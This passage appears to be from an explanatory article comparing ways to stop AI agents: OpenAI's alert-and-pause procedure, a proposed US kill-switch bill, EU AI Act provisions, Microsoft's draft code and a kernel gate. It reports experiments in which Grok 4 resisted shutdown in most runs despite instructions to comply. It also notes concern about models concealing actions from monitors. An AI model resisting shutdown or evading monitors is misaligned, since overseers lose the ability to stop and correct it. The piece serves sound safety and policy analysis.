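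Staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to stop the model, which is a sensible default. But an agent that ran one command every five seconds could run 360 commands in that time. The procedure can keep an incident from growing, but only a gate could have prevented a deletion in the first minute. The pause itself doesn't depend on what the model writes, but the alerts do to some extent, because they come partly from monitoring its written reasoning.

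OpenAI then said in a letter to two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). One recipient, Representative Greg Casar (2026), who dates the letter to 31 August, replied that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that its tests had continued both times. He also complained that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. A faster shutdown would not have helped if the monitor was off or if nobody had decided that its alerts should stop a test.

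A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the government order an AI system stopped. Congressional records list it as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July, and Reuters described it as pending in early September. The sponsor's text, dated 13 July, covers commercial systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company and its affiliates earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down.

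The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. An incident could be unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Interference with a lawful shutdown or a model's concealment of its actions from a monitor could also qualify, so the government would not always have to wait for physical harm. The text sets no deadline for the stop itself. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and ignoring it could cost up to $20 million a day.

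The drafters did consider those who depend on a model. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to take into account gradual measures, including a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Stopping a widely used model would interrupt thousands of tasks at once, some of them halfway through. An earlier version might be a good substitute, but it would not be a verified backup, and it could share the newer version's mistakes.

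Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Cutting the database agent's power halfway through its work would not meet that requirement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that, since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has allowed the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

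Microsoft takes a different approach in a draft code of conduct that requires its own models to accept shutdown. The rule describes how a model should behave and could complement an outside stop, but it can't replace one.

| Stop | What triggers it | How fast | Does the model have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel | A forbidden action, or an operator's kill switch | Before the next action takes effect | No, if it has no other route |
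| OpenAI's current procedure | An automated alert, followed by a decision by staff | Up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | Not for the pause, but partly for the alert |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A government order after an incident | No fixed deadline | No, but the company does |
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | A decision by the European Commission | Probably slow, since it is a regulatory decision | No, but the company does |
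| Microsoft's draft code | An instruction to the model | As soon as the model complies | Yes |

### How often models comply

In the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 carried on in 72% of runs despite a plain instruction to comply. Thorstad reports that the rate was still 67% when the researchers told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if that interfered with its task, but fell to 2% when they told it that this instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Wording can therefore make a large difference, which is more encouraging for people who write instructions in advance than for an operator typing one in a hurry.

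Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some leading models. Thorstad objects that they studied a single task and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining problem. Dobrin and Chmiel draw the opposite practical lesson from similar evidence and assume no cooperation from the AI.

An engineer can choose how to stop the database agent without predicting what a model would do in a catastrophe. If a company told 10,000 agents at once to stop and 2% carried on, 200 would still be running, and it would be hard to know in advance which ones. Restricting each agent's account would prevent all of them from deleting the old database, including any that had misunderstood the instruction.
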